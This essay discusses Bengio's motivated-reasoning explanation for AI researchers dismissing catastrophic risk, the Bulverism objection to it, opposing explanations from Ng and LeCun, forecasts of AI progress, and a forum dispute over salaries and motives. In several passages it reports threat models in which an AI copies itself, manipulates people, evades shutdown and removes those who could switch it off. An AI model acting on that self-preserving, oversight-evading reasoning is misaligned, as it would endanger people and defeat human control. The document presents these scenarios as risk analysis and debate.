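# Bengio's psychological explanation of why AI researchers dismiss catastrophic risk, and the Bulverism objection

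## What Bengio's 2023 essay says

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a founder of deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data that underlies most current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, according to *Portrait of Yoshua Bengio*, a biography on the site of Mila, the research institute he founded. On 12 August 2023 he posted an essay on his website about catastrophic risk from AI, which is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, either because people misuse it or because it escapes human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Bengio wanted to know why leading researchers disagree so strongly about these dangers, and part of his answer was psychological. People who have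 given their careers to AI find it painful to think that their work may be destructive, which makes reassuring arguments attractive.

Bengio's account of why AI researchers dismiss catastrophic risk is a motive explanation, which explains a person's belief by their interests, feelings or identity and leaves their reasons aside. The usual objection to such explanations is that they are Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how they came to be wrong, without first showing that they are. How far this objection applies to Bengio depends on what his essay says, which is milder than its reputation suggests.

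### The setting

In March 2023 Bengio became the first signatory of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago", but that an unexpected acceleration had changed his opinion. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, he told a press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions.

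At the end of May Bengio signed a second statement, from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it too. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that Bengio described several routes to disaster, including a badly specified goal and a system that adopts harmful subgoals while pursuing the goal a human gave it. He thought that, further in the future, AI systems might come under a kind of evolutionary pressure to behave selfishly, as animals do. Some people in the AI community objected that talk of an apocalypse distracted from harms that AI companies were already causing. TIME reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

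LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected any delay. "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?" he asked, as Pringle (2023) reported in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*. He had argued four years earlier that intelligence does not by itself bring a drive to dominate. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a public debate series in Toronto, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke in favour, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away. LeCun could accept a similar date for human-level AI, but he expected it to come from something other than large language models and expected engineers to make it safe. Mitchell saw no existential danger in the foreseeable future and thought the discussion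 distracted from misinformation and bias.

By August, Bengio had heard directly from the sceptics, who think catastrophic risk from AI is very small or not worth present concern. He knew their first-order arguments, which are about whether advanced AI is dangerous rather than about the people who hold a view on it.

On 31 May the BBC ran a web headline saying that Bengio "feels 'lost' over life's work", which was the immediate prompt for *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio opens the essay by writing that he never made that statement to the BBC or anyone else. He says he told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who, like him, had built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society. In *Fortune*, Pringle quoted him as adding in the same interview, "You could say I feel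 lost. But you have to keep going". Bengio's own quotation from the interview does not include those words. If both versions are accurate, his denial is a little too sweeping, because he did tentatively use the word "lost", though he can fairly deny saying that he felt lost over his life's work.

### How Bengio changed his mind

Most of the essay is a chronology. Bengio began research in 1986, looking for a few simple principles behind intelligence, much as physicists look for simple laws. For most of the time since, he gave no thought to dual use, the potential for the same tool to serve good and bad ends, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. About a decade before the essay, industry began to take over the field, and he started to think harder about AI's effects on society, mostly benefits such as drug discovery and work on climate change. But he was also active in AI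 ethics. Discussions he started with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, and he later led an international working group on responsible AI.

Bengio also met the argument for existential risk early, when he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that AI systems might pursue ends that people never intended. Bengio says he understood this intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

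His reasons at the time were ones many in the field still gave in 2023, he notes. Human-level AI seemed plausible but decades to centuries away, and he expected society to gain large benefits long before any danger arrived. The systems in his lab were so incompetent compared with humans that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. Designing safety mechanisms in advance also seemed difficult, because human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods. Bengio reports these first-order arguments as things he believed, but adds that he was "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe.

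Nearly all of this depended on the danger being distant, so a shorter timetable could undo most of it at once. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still weak at "system 2" thinking, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed than doubtful. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 was visibly better again, and he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and longer training or more and better data. Bengio himself had spent over two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap.

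He therefore changed his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Counting from August 2023, that means between 2028 and 2043. He offers no calculation for the estimate, which is a judgement from someone who knew the missing pieces well, partly because he was trying to develop them.

An early arrival is alarming only if the AI is dangerous, and Bengio's first argument that it would be comes from Hinton. In a talk at Cambridge that May, Hinton had argued that a machine using the same principles as human intelligence would soon surpass people because it runs on digital hardware. Computers calculate exactly and can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second. A large group of machines can therefore learn in parallel from far more data than one person ever meets. Bengio adds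 that a bad actor could turn a harmless system into a malicious one at almost no cost, with some clever prompting or a little further training on a small set of examples. AutoGPT, a program that turned a language model into an agent acting on the internet, had shown that people could add autonomy just as cheaply. After reading further in AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He gives little argument for that conclusion in the essay, and he answers sceptics point by point in other writings.

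### The psychological mechanism

After this history, Bengio turns to psychology and gives the core of his explanation in one paragraph. He says most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and this self-image motivates them to continue. Accepting an argument that their work may contribute to a catastrophe would mean questioning their own role and the value of what they have done, which is painful. Bengio writes that human nature inclines people to brush such thoughts aside or to seek relief by "finding comfort in reassuring arguments". If he is right, those arguments appeal to researchers partly because they bring relief, whatever their merits.

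Bengio describes feeling the pain himself. He often thinks about his grandchild, who was 20 months old at the time, and on some days he wishes he could push the whole subject away and be as he was before 2023. Later that month he told TIME that it was as if someone had informed him "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust.

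Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. People who reason this way hold unwelcome evidence to a much higher standard than welcome evidence, though they do look at both and are not lying. An observer may find this very hard to detect. For example, Bengio's search for ChatGPT's failures is what someone protecting a comfortable belief would do, but also what any competent scientist would do with a new system.

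Bengio does not use the term in the essay, but writes of "confirmation or self-serving biases". Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one likes the belief. Self-serving bias, which is closer to what he describes, tilts a person's judgement towards their own credit or advantage. He cites no psychological research and relies on introspection. Whether one person's experience is good evidence for a general mechanism is a separate question.

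Bengio attributes the bias to identity and does not mention salaries or shares. Money would not explain his own case very well. He had advised Microsoft, but TIME noted that higher pay in industry had never tempted him away from the university. On his account, a tenured professor with no financial stake could be as prone to the bias as an employee of an AI company.

### The limits Bengio sets

Bengio applies his explanation to himself throughout. He thinks biases affected his thinking before he changed his mind and are "most likely still involved" in it. He names no sceptics. He describes the colleagues he disagrees with as "generally rational" people who share his humanist values, and calls almost all AI researchers "incredibly smart and devoted". He asks "people on both sides of this debate" who have taken strong positions to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

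The essay treats the two sides less evenly than its invitation suggests. Bengio explains only one psychological mechanism in detail, and it leads towards dismissing the risk. He gives no similar explanation of how someone might come to exaggerate it, although his feelings for his grandchild would be an obvious place to start. He also writes at one point of what may happen "if we continue denying the risks of powerful technologies". A sceptic could reasonably feel that the essay is more about sceptics than about anyone else.

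Bengio is firmer about overconfidence, which he criticises in both directions. He writes that expressing certainty of coming doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction are equally at odds with an open mind. Nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction. He draws a comparison with machine learning. If researchers fit several models to the same data, choosing each one to make the data as probable as possible, the models can agree where there is data and diverge wildly where there is none. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, averages over every view that fits the facts rather than picking one, and gives more weight to the likelier views. Suppose someone puts 80% on a view that makes the chance of catastrophe 1%, and 20% on a view that makes it 30%. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. That is far from certain doom but well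 above the 1% from the view they think is probably right. The result depends on which views fit "facts and logic", and sceptics and worriers disagree about that too.

Near the end, Bengio separates caution in science from caution in decisions, a distinction he credits to the researcher Allan Dafoe. His example is a disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, which began in 1939, over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In Szilard's recollection, which Bengio quotes with a figure of 10% added in brackets, Fermi thought it was conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume that the reaction would happen and "take all the necessary precautions". Two people can agree on a probability and still disagree about what caution requires. A scientist who declines to assert an unproven danger is following good practice, but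 may need to prepare for that danger when advising on policy.

This passage offers a source of disagreement that involves no bias. Bengio gives another when he remarks that AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments, but on this question they have no statistics from past dealings with machines smarter than people. They have to reason more as social scientists do, from limited evidence, and honest people will differ. Motive is part of his explanation, but he never says how much of it.

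### The October 2026 letter

Bengio later moved into technical safety research and founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. This research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" by January 2026, according to *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). In October 2026 he wrote about his own psychology again, in an open letter to employees of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. The news site Transformer published the letter as *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

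In the letter he does use the term. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he writes, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He used to tell himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that other people would find fixes in time. He judges himself more harshly here than in the 2023 essay, where he presented his old reasons as arguments and credited new evidence with changing his mind. In the letter he attributes the old belief to his need for it. He also gives a simpler timeline in the letter, saying that his "cognitive dissonance", the strain of holding conflicting beliefs, became too much when ChatGPT came out. In the essay he first looked for the program's faults, and his view then shifted slowly over two seasons.

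Bengio stops short of applying this diagnosis to his readers, though he may well want them to see the parallel with his own story. After telling that story, he says that his purpose is "not to pass judgement" on those who stay, and he grants that they have "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He describes lab staff differently, as people who believe in the risk and carry on anyway. He takes this description from Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part safely, even if they see a decent chance of everything spinning out of control.

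Bengio is blunter about the heads of the AI companies. He mentions their shareholders, their profit incentives and the race they believe they are in, and says they do not act like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He also rejects their case for racing on its merits, saying that no company is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China.

Bengio first asks the employees to reflect honestly on whether they want to keep contributing to work that could bring humanity closer to disaster. He then asks those who put safety first to resign, and suggests LawZero as a place they could go. He writes that LawZero has more than $200 million in new commitments from the governments of Canada and Germany, but that it and similar groups lack time "and people like you".

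## The Bulverism objection and the replies to it

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, described Bulverism in a magazine column in 1941 and expanded the piece under that name in 1944. His rule is that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". In his example, Lewis has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance, but someone else suspects wishful thinking. To settle the question, the doubter has to check the arithmetic rather than examine Lewis's state of mind. If the arithmetic is correct, the money is there, however much Lewis wanted it. If the doubter finds an error, it may then be worth asking why Lewis made it, and wishful thinking is one possible answer.

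C. S. Lewis named Bulverism after a character he invented, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He concludes that you don't need to refute an argument to dismiss it. The father is right, since this is a theorem in Euclid, but the mother's reply would sound just as good if he were wrong. Lewis feared that both sides of any quarrel would start explaining away each other's views instead of refuting them.

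The objection to Bengio's essay applies Lewis's argument to a new case and does not come from any particular critic. It combines two charges that are easily confused. The first is that Bengio commits the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false by where the belief in it came from. He would commit it if he reasoned that sceptics have a motive to dismiss the risk and are therefore wrong. The second is that he takes the sceptics' error for granted and goes straight to its causes, which a writer can do without inferring anything from a motive.

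### Testing the essay

Bengio's text gives little support to the charge of genetic fallacy. He never writes that the sceptics are wrong because their view is comforting. He concludes from the possibility of bias that everyone should "be careful to avoid making overconfident statements". That is fair, because a bias of unknown size gives a person reason to hold a view less firmly, though it does not show which view is true. He also advises researchers to give weight to opinions they reject, as long as these fit the facts, which would be strange advice if he thought that the motive behind an opinion was enough to refute it.

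The skipped step is more serious. Bengio says that human nature inclines people to brush painful thoughts aside rather than "face the full horror of such possibilities". He thus treats the danger as real and calm as a way of avoiding it. A few lines earlier, he explains why it is hard to accept "the logical conclusions that follow", which assumes that they do follow. A sceptic who thinks the case for catastrophe fails has no such conclusion to accept or painful thought to brush aside.

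Bengio could answer that he wrote of "possibilities" and assumes only that catastrophe is possible, which many sceptics grant. But this defence weakens his explanation. A researcher who considers a possible disaster, judges it very unlikely and goes back to work has not avoided thinking about it. The researcher is avoiding the danger only if it is likely enough to deserve more attention than they give it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

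### An argument that motives leave untouched

In July 2023, a few weeks before Bengio's essay, the magazine *Noema* published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues. Three of the four AI researchers were from Mila, Bengio's institute, and the other was from Google. They argue that one species can wipe out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing the climate or habitat it depends on, and that superior intelligence is not the key factor. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

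Richards and colleagues then argue that AI currently fits none of these patterns. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, so a superintelligent system, meaning one better than humans at almost any cognitive task, would presumably want to keep them alive. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the logistics between them ran without human labour. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, because robotics advances much more slowly than software. Each major step towards it would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene. They see another checkpoint in any decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. They oppose making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, though they do not call extinction impossible or want research on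 it to stop.

Even if all four were drawn to this argument because they found it comforting, a chip factory would still need just as many workers. To answer the article, a critic has to show that AI could stop depending on people sooner than the four think, that people would miss the checkpoints, or that dependence offers less protection than it seems to.

Richards and colleagues also speculate about what AI researchers privately believe. They suspect that most would not want to halt all research or put it under controls like those on nuclear weapons, and they infer that these researchers recognise "at some level" that extinction is a remote prospect. Bengio suspects that colleagues who carry on with their work are pushing a painful thought away. Both explanations fit the researchers' behaviour, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

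### Bengio's answers to the sceptics

Bengio has three replies to the charge that he explains why researchers dismiss the risk without first showing that they are wrong. The first is that his essay gives reasons before it turns to psychology. Those reasons help his case on timing, but on control he mostly states his conclusion without arguing for it.

Bengio can also reply that the essay is largely a confession. In his own case he followed Lewis's order, first deciding that his old view was mistaken and then asking how he had come to hold it. But his colleagues have not said that they were mistaken, and he extends the diagnosis to them with the words "most of us" and "human nature".

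His best reply is that he did work through the sum, in other places. Earlier that summer he had published a list of 22 questions in the voice of a sceptic, with his answers. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, begins by admitting that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He also invites readers to break their estimate of the risk into four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

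- A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B is the chance that, if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C is the chance that, if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D is the chance that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even then.

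The overall risk is roughly A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Someone who puts A at 50%, B at 50%, C at 40% and D at 80% gets 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7%. Raising A to 100% doubles the risk to 14%, but also raising D to 99% lowers it to 0.7%. A person can therefore be certain that superhuman AI will arrive and still consistently think the danger is small.

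Because Bengio assumes no relevant change in regulation, the formula leaves out most of the interventions that Richards and colleagues rely on in *Noema*. A high result would be a good reason to act, but it would not show that people will fail to do so.

Bengio concedes that current systems lack fundamental pieces, and that researchers who get past one obstacle often find another behind it. But he points out that billions of dollars are going into the missing pieces, and says nobody can rule out success within a few years. A longer essay from a year later, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, adds that laws and treaties can take decades to put in place, and that most researchers, including Bengio, had not expected ChatGPT's abilities so soon. This is a good answer to anyone who is sure that the danger is distant, because it needs only a reasonable chance that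 the danger arrives early. His figures are less precise than they look, though, since he calls 5 to 20 years a 95% interval in the FAQ and a 90% interval in the August essay.

Bengio's answer to the claim that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI is less complete. In the FAQ he says that the system might gain power too quickly or too quietly for anyone to react, that it might copy itself, and that people who relied on its services might resist turning it off. It could also pay or manipulate people to do physical work. In the 2024 essay he argues that an AI that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up AI research, then robotics. Once robots could do the physical work, a system with the goal of preserving itself would have a reason to get rid of the people who might switch it off.

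That last step partly agrees with Richards and colleagues, since AI replaces human labour before dispensing with humans. The remaining disagreement is over how long this would take and whether people would use the time. Bengio gives a plausible mechanism for a short transition but no evidence on how fast mines and power stations could follow. The *Noema* argument also has a gap, because a system that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge. Permanent disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe, and AI's dependence on people does much less to rule it out than to rule out extinction.

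Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, a group of philosophers and AI policy researchers, later examined the same exchange in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They set out the checkpoints argument as numbered premises and separate the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They find the later ones unconvincing because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They think the decision whether to build such a system is a more promising checkpoint, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to avoid building it. AI models have developed abilities their makers did not predict, and no leading lab joined the six-month pause that Bengio and others called for in 2023.

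Their point about recognition and cooperation is stronger than their point about the later checkpoints. They define a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion, and then infer that it could get round human safeguards, but much of that conclusion is already in the definition. Trading and persuasion also work through other people, so these examples do not show that an AI could manage without people. One of the group, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. By Lewis's rule, his affiliation is no reason to reject the analysis, and the weaknesses described here do not depend on it.

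Richards and colleagues also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite loss makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence may be. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero will outweigh every other problem. Bengio replies that he needs neither infinite losses nor tiny probabilities. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. Insurance and disaster planning routinely deal with 5% chances of very large finite losses, so the comparison with Pascal fails. But the survey does not establish that the 5% figure is correct. Richards and colleagues think the true figure is far lower, and Bengio's reply on this point relies on other people's opinions, whose weight as evidence is a separate question.

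They also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as surveillance and biased models. Bengio answers that nobody tells climate campaigners to ignore future sea levels because droughts have already begun. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this distraction and note that US politicians kept passing measures on deepfakes, fraud and bias while the debate about extinction grew. Even if the warnings did distract people, that would be a drawback of issuing them and would not reduce the danger.

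Bengio sometimes discusses his opponents as well as their arguments. In the 2024 essay he writes that calls to speed up AI often come from very rich people and corporate lobbies with a "vested financial interest", and that many arguments for not worrying are only the intuitions of people who feel certain. Before the remark about money, he replies to the argument itself by saying that a faster cure for cancer is not worth a serious risk of everyone dying. He therefore follows Lewis's order there, refuting the view before explaining why people hold it, but the motive adds nothing to the reply. The remark about intuitions is fair only if the arguments he chose to answer are the sceptics' best, and he does not discuss the *Noema* article by name in either piece.

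### How the sceptics' premises have fared

By late 2026, part of the sceptics' case can be checked, namely the belief that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. Bengio once shared this belief, and much of the sceptics' calm rested on it. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), a philosophical paper, divides the case for existential risk into two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Evidence about timing bears mainly on the first.

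*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in the equivalent 2022 survey. The same respondents gave 2116 as the 50% date for automating every occupation. Because these two similar-sounding questions produced answers almost seventy years apart, none of the dates should be treated as very precise.

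More recent forecasts have mostly turned out too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematics questions, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. By September the best score was 94%. Most forecasters had not expected large effects on employment and economic output by then, and no such effects had appeared.

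Forecasters have not always been so far off, and the largest surprises came in 2026. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Predictions for programming and computer use were also fairly close. The only score far above the median prediction was on a test of cybersecurity skills, where the gap was 20 percentage points.

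The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its estimates in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than use the best human researchers working without AI. Bengio's 2023 range for human-level AI does not begin until 2028.

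Others still expect AGI to take decades. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score such predictions, reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a median date of 2050. The panel used a demanding standard: AI must outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the summer's results in mathematics, and Todd found that its earlier forecasts had often been too slow. So the view that AGI is centuries away now looks very hard to defend, but the view that it is decades away remains a serious minority or even majority opinion, depending on whom one asks and how one defines AGI.

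None of this settles whether people would lose control of AI. A proof of a famous conjecture shows that an AI can reason very well, but it doesn't show what the AI will try to do or whether anyone could stop it. Some sceptics' arguments never depended on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood that view. In Bengio's formula, the evidence since 2023 has raised A but left most of the argument about C and D unchanged.

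Richards and colleagues expected the checkpoints to protect people partly because fully automating the economy would take a long time. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the software part of that process will be much shorter, and people will have less time to notice that something is wrong. The physical part may still be slow, since even a brilliant program needs materials such as copper to be mined. How much protection remains depends on robotics and politics, and forecasts of mathematics scores are little help in predicting either.

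Lewis's condition has been largely met on timing. Researchers who were confident that human-level AI was centuries away made a mistake, and it is now legitimate to ask why. Bengio would say that they needed to believe it. But the pattern of errors Todd found does not particularly favour this explanation. Superforecasters and the general public, few of whom had built a career on AI, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, but they also know more about the subject, which could hide a bias. Still, people with nothing to protect made the same mistake on a larger scale, and Todd, who takes the risks seriously, made it too. A simpler explanation is that almost everyone finds rapid change hard to predict.

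## The same explanation aimed at people who warn about AI

Fourteen months after Bengio's essay, Andrew Ng offered a psychological explanation of the opposite position. Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and later the education company DeepLearning.AI, which publishes the newsletter The Batch. His letter to its readers appeared online as *The Psychology of AI Doom*, and the emailed edition, The Batch (2024), is dated 30 October 2024. Ng asks why some people who know AI well take "extreme positions" on safety and warn of human extinction, and he looks for the answer in what they gain by doing so.

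### Ng's explanation beside Bengio's

Most of the gains on Ng's list are commercial or political. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to heavily regulate their competitors, including those who release open models that anyone can download. A few entrepreneurs excite investors by hinting that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Raising fears is a cheap way to get publicity, and it lets a company or a legislator pose as the saviour. Rules on AI also create customers for firms that help developers comply with them. Ng's example is a "prominent backer" of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had recently vetoed. In the emailed letter, Ng calls this person's conflict of interest "undisclosed", a word missing from the web version.

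Ng says he has seen people start with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. He says that after a few such steps, some of them keep going because of commitment and consistency bias, the feeling that they must stay in line with their earlier statements.

In Bengio's account, a threat to the researcher's self-image causes pain, and a reassuring argument relieves it. Ng's campaigner makes a mild remark, is praised for it, makes a stronger one, and then finds it hard to back down because of a desire to be consistent. Bengio is explaining why people keep a private belief, while Ng is mostly explaining why their public statements get stronger. The commercial incentives Ng lists would work just as well on someone who didn't believe the warning at all. His charge is therefore harsher, since he suspects some people of fooling others,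 whereas Bengio suspects his colleagues of fooling themselves.

Consistency bias also puts the same pressure on a researcher who has said for ten years that the danger is near as on one who has said it is remote. Bengio resisted that pressure when he publicly reversed his position in 2023, but it may well make him reluctant to change his mind again now.

Ng's letter gives no argument against the risk itself. He calls the scenarios "science fiction" and the dangers unrealistic, and cites his letter from the previous Halloween for the claim that exaggerated fears do real harm. Like the complaint about distraction, that claim is about the effects of the warnings, not whether they are true. The rest of the issue covers fears about electricity use, programmers' jobs and the spread of AI-generated training data, and for each it gives evidence and judges how scared to be. Ng offers only a psychological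 explanation for fears of extinction. By Lewis's rule, his letter is therefore more exposed to the charge of Bulverism than Bengio's essay, which at least gave reasons for its timetable.

Ng nearly makes this objection himself. He writes that he usually argues about the merits of a policy because "the motivations that underlie any specific person's actions are hard to guess", and that arguments of substance carry the most weight. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the first half of his letter.

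### LeCun's charges and Bengio's reply

The commercial part of Ng's case was already a year old. At the end of October 2023, LeCun accused some of the most prominent founders in AI of "fear-mongering" to control how the technology develops, according to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He argued that exaggerated talk of extinction could lead governments to adopt rules that hurt these founders' competitors, and that the real catastrophe would be "a small number of companies" controlling AI. Ng said the same week that big technology companies were exaggerating the risk to suppress open-source competition.

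LeCun treated Hinton and Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winners, differently. He wrote to Hinton that "You and Yoshua are inadvertently helping" those who want to protect their business by banning open research and open models. By writing "inadvertently", he grants that they are sincere. He objects only to what he predicts their warnings will cause.

Bengio responded to LeCun's claim about risk rather than his motives, though he could have pointed out that LeCun worked for Meta, which released its own models openly and stood to lose from a ban. He told Business Insider that LeCun could not know the risk was absent because "nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to claim there was none without strong evidence. Bengio said that LeCun himself thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a few decades, and that with that much uncertainty "the stakes are too high". He also shared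 part of LeCun's worry, calling the concentration of power the "number two problem" after existential risk, and urged governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies.

This reply is relevant but incomplete. Nobody can produce strong evidence that a future technology will never cause a disaster, so demanding it would count against almost any new technology. Bengio also needs a positive reason to think the danger is likely enough to matter. He tried to give one in his list of questions and answers that summer.

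### The dispute over Mechanize

Mechanize is a start-up whose long-term goal is "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". In November 2025 its founders attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems alien goals, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think a better comparison is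 a child's upbringing, which shapes values fairly predictably.

Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can sometimes resist control but cannot take over, giving developers time to find and fix faults. These are arguments about the risk itself, and readers can answer them on their merits. One commenter objected that developers adjust all those connections through a few simple scoring rules, so direct access to the connections does not give them fine control over what the network learns.

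*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* reached the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, in January 2026. Most of the discussion was about other topics, but two commenters debated financial motives. Nick Laing called the essay's arguments "reasonable" but found it hard to read them in good faith, because the company's business model depends on speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this logic "cuts both ways". MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and Bouchard thought they would probably lose that money if they announced that extinction was very unlikely. Bouchard also doubted that their experience would be worth much anywhere else.

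Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, answered that these are ordinary sums in the AI industry. A researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000 before shares, while Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Another commenter, RobertM, wrote that Soares used to be an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily earn more by going back, and that Yudkowsky's market value as a writer was well above his pay.

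Yudkowsky said he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he decided that making AI safe might require separate work, and in the early 2020s he concluded that this work would not be finished in time and turned to warning the public. Both changes were toward greater worry, so they are weak evidence that he was free to become less worried. Still, he took a real financial risk by announcing the first change to a donor who had been paying for rapid progress.

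Barnett thought money was a very weak explanation of Yudkowsky's views and a more plausible one of his own, since he stands to profit far more. But he wrote that he had publicly argued against AI risk since at least 2023, well before he intended to start a company, and that social circles influence people more than money does. If his dates are right, money did not cause his opinion, though it could still help sustain it.

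These details made the motive explanations more accurate. By the end of the thread, a careful reader had reason to think that money explains little about Yudkowsky, and that Barnett has much more at stake but probably held his view before he had that stake, though the reader had learned nothing about gradient descent. Bouchard had brought up the salaries only to show how easily anyone can make such accusations, and regretted that only one comment so far had dealt with the essay's substance.

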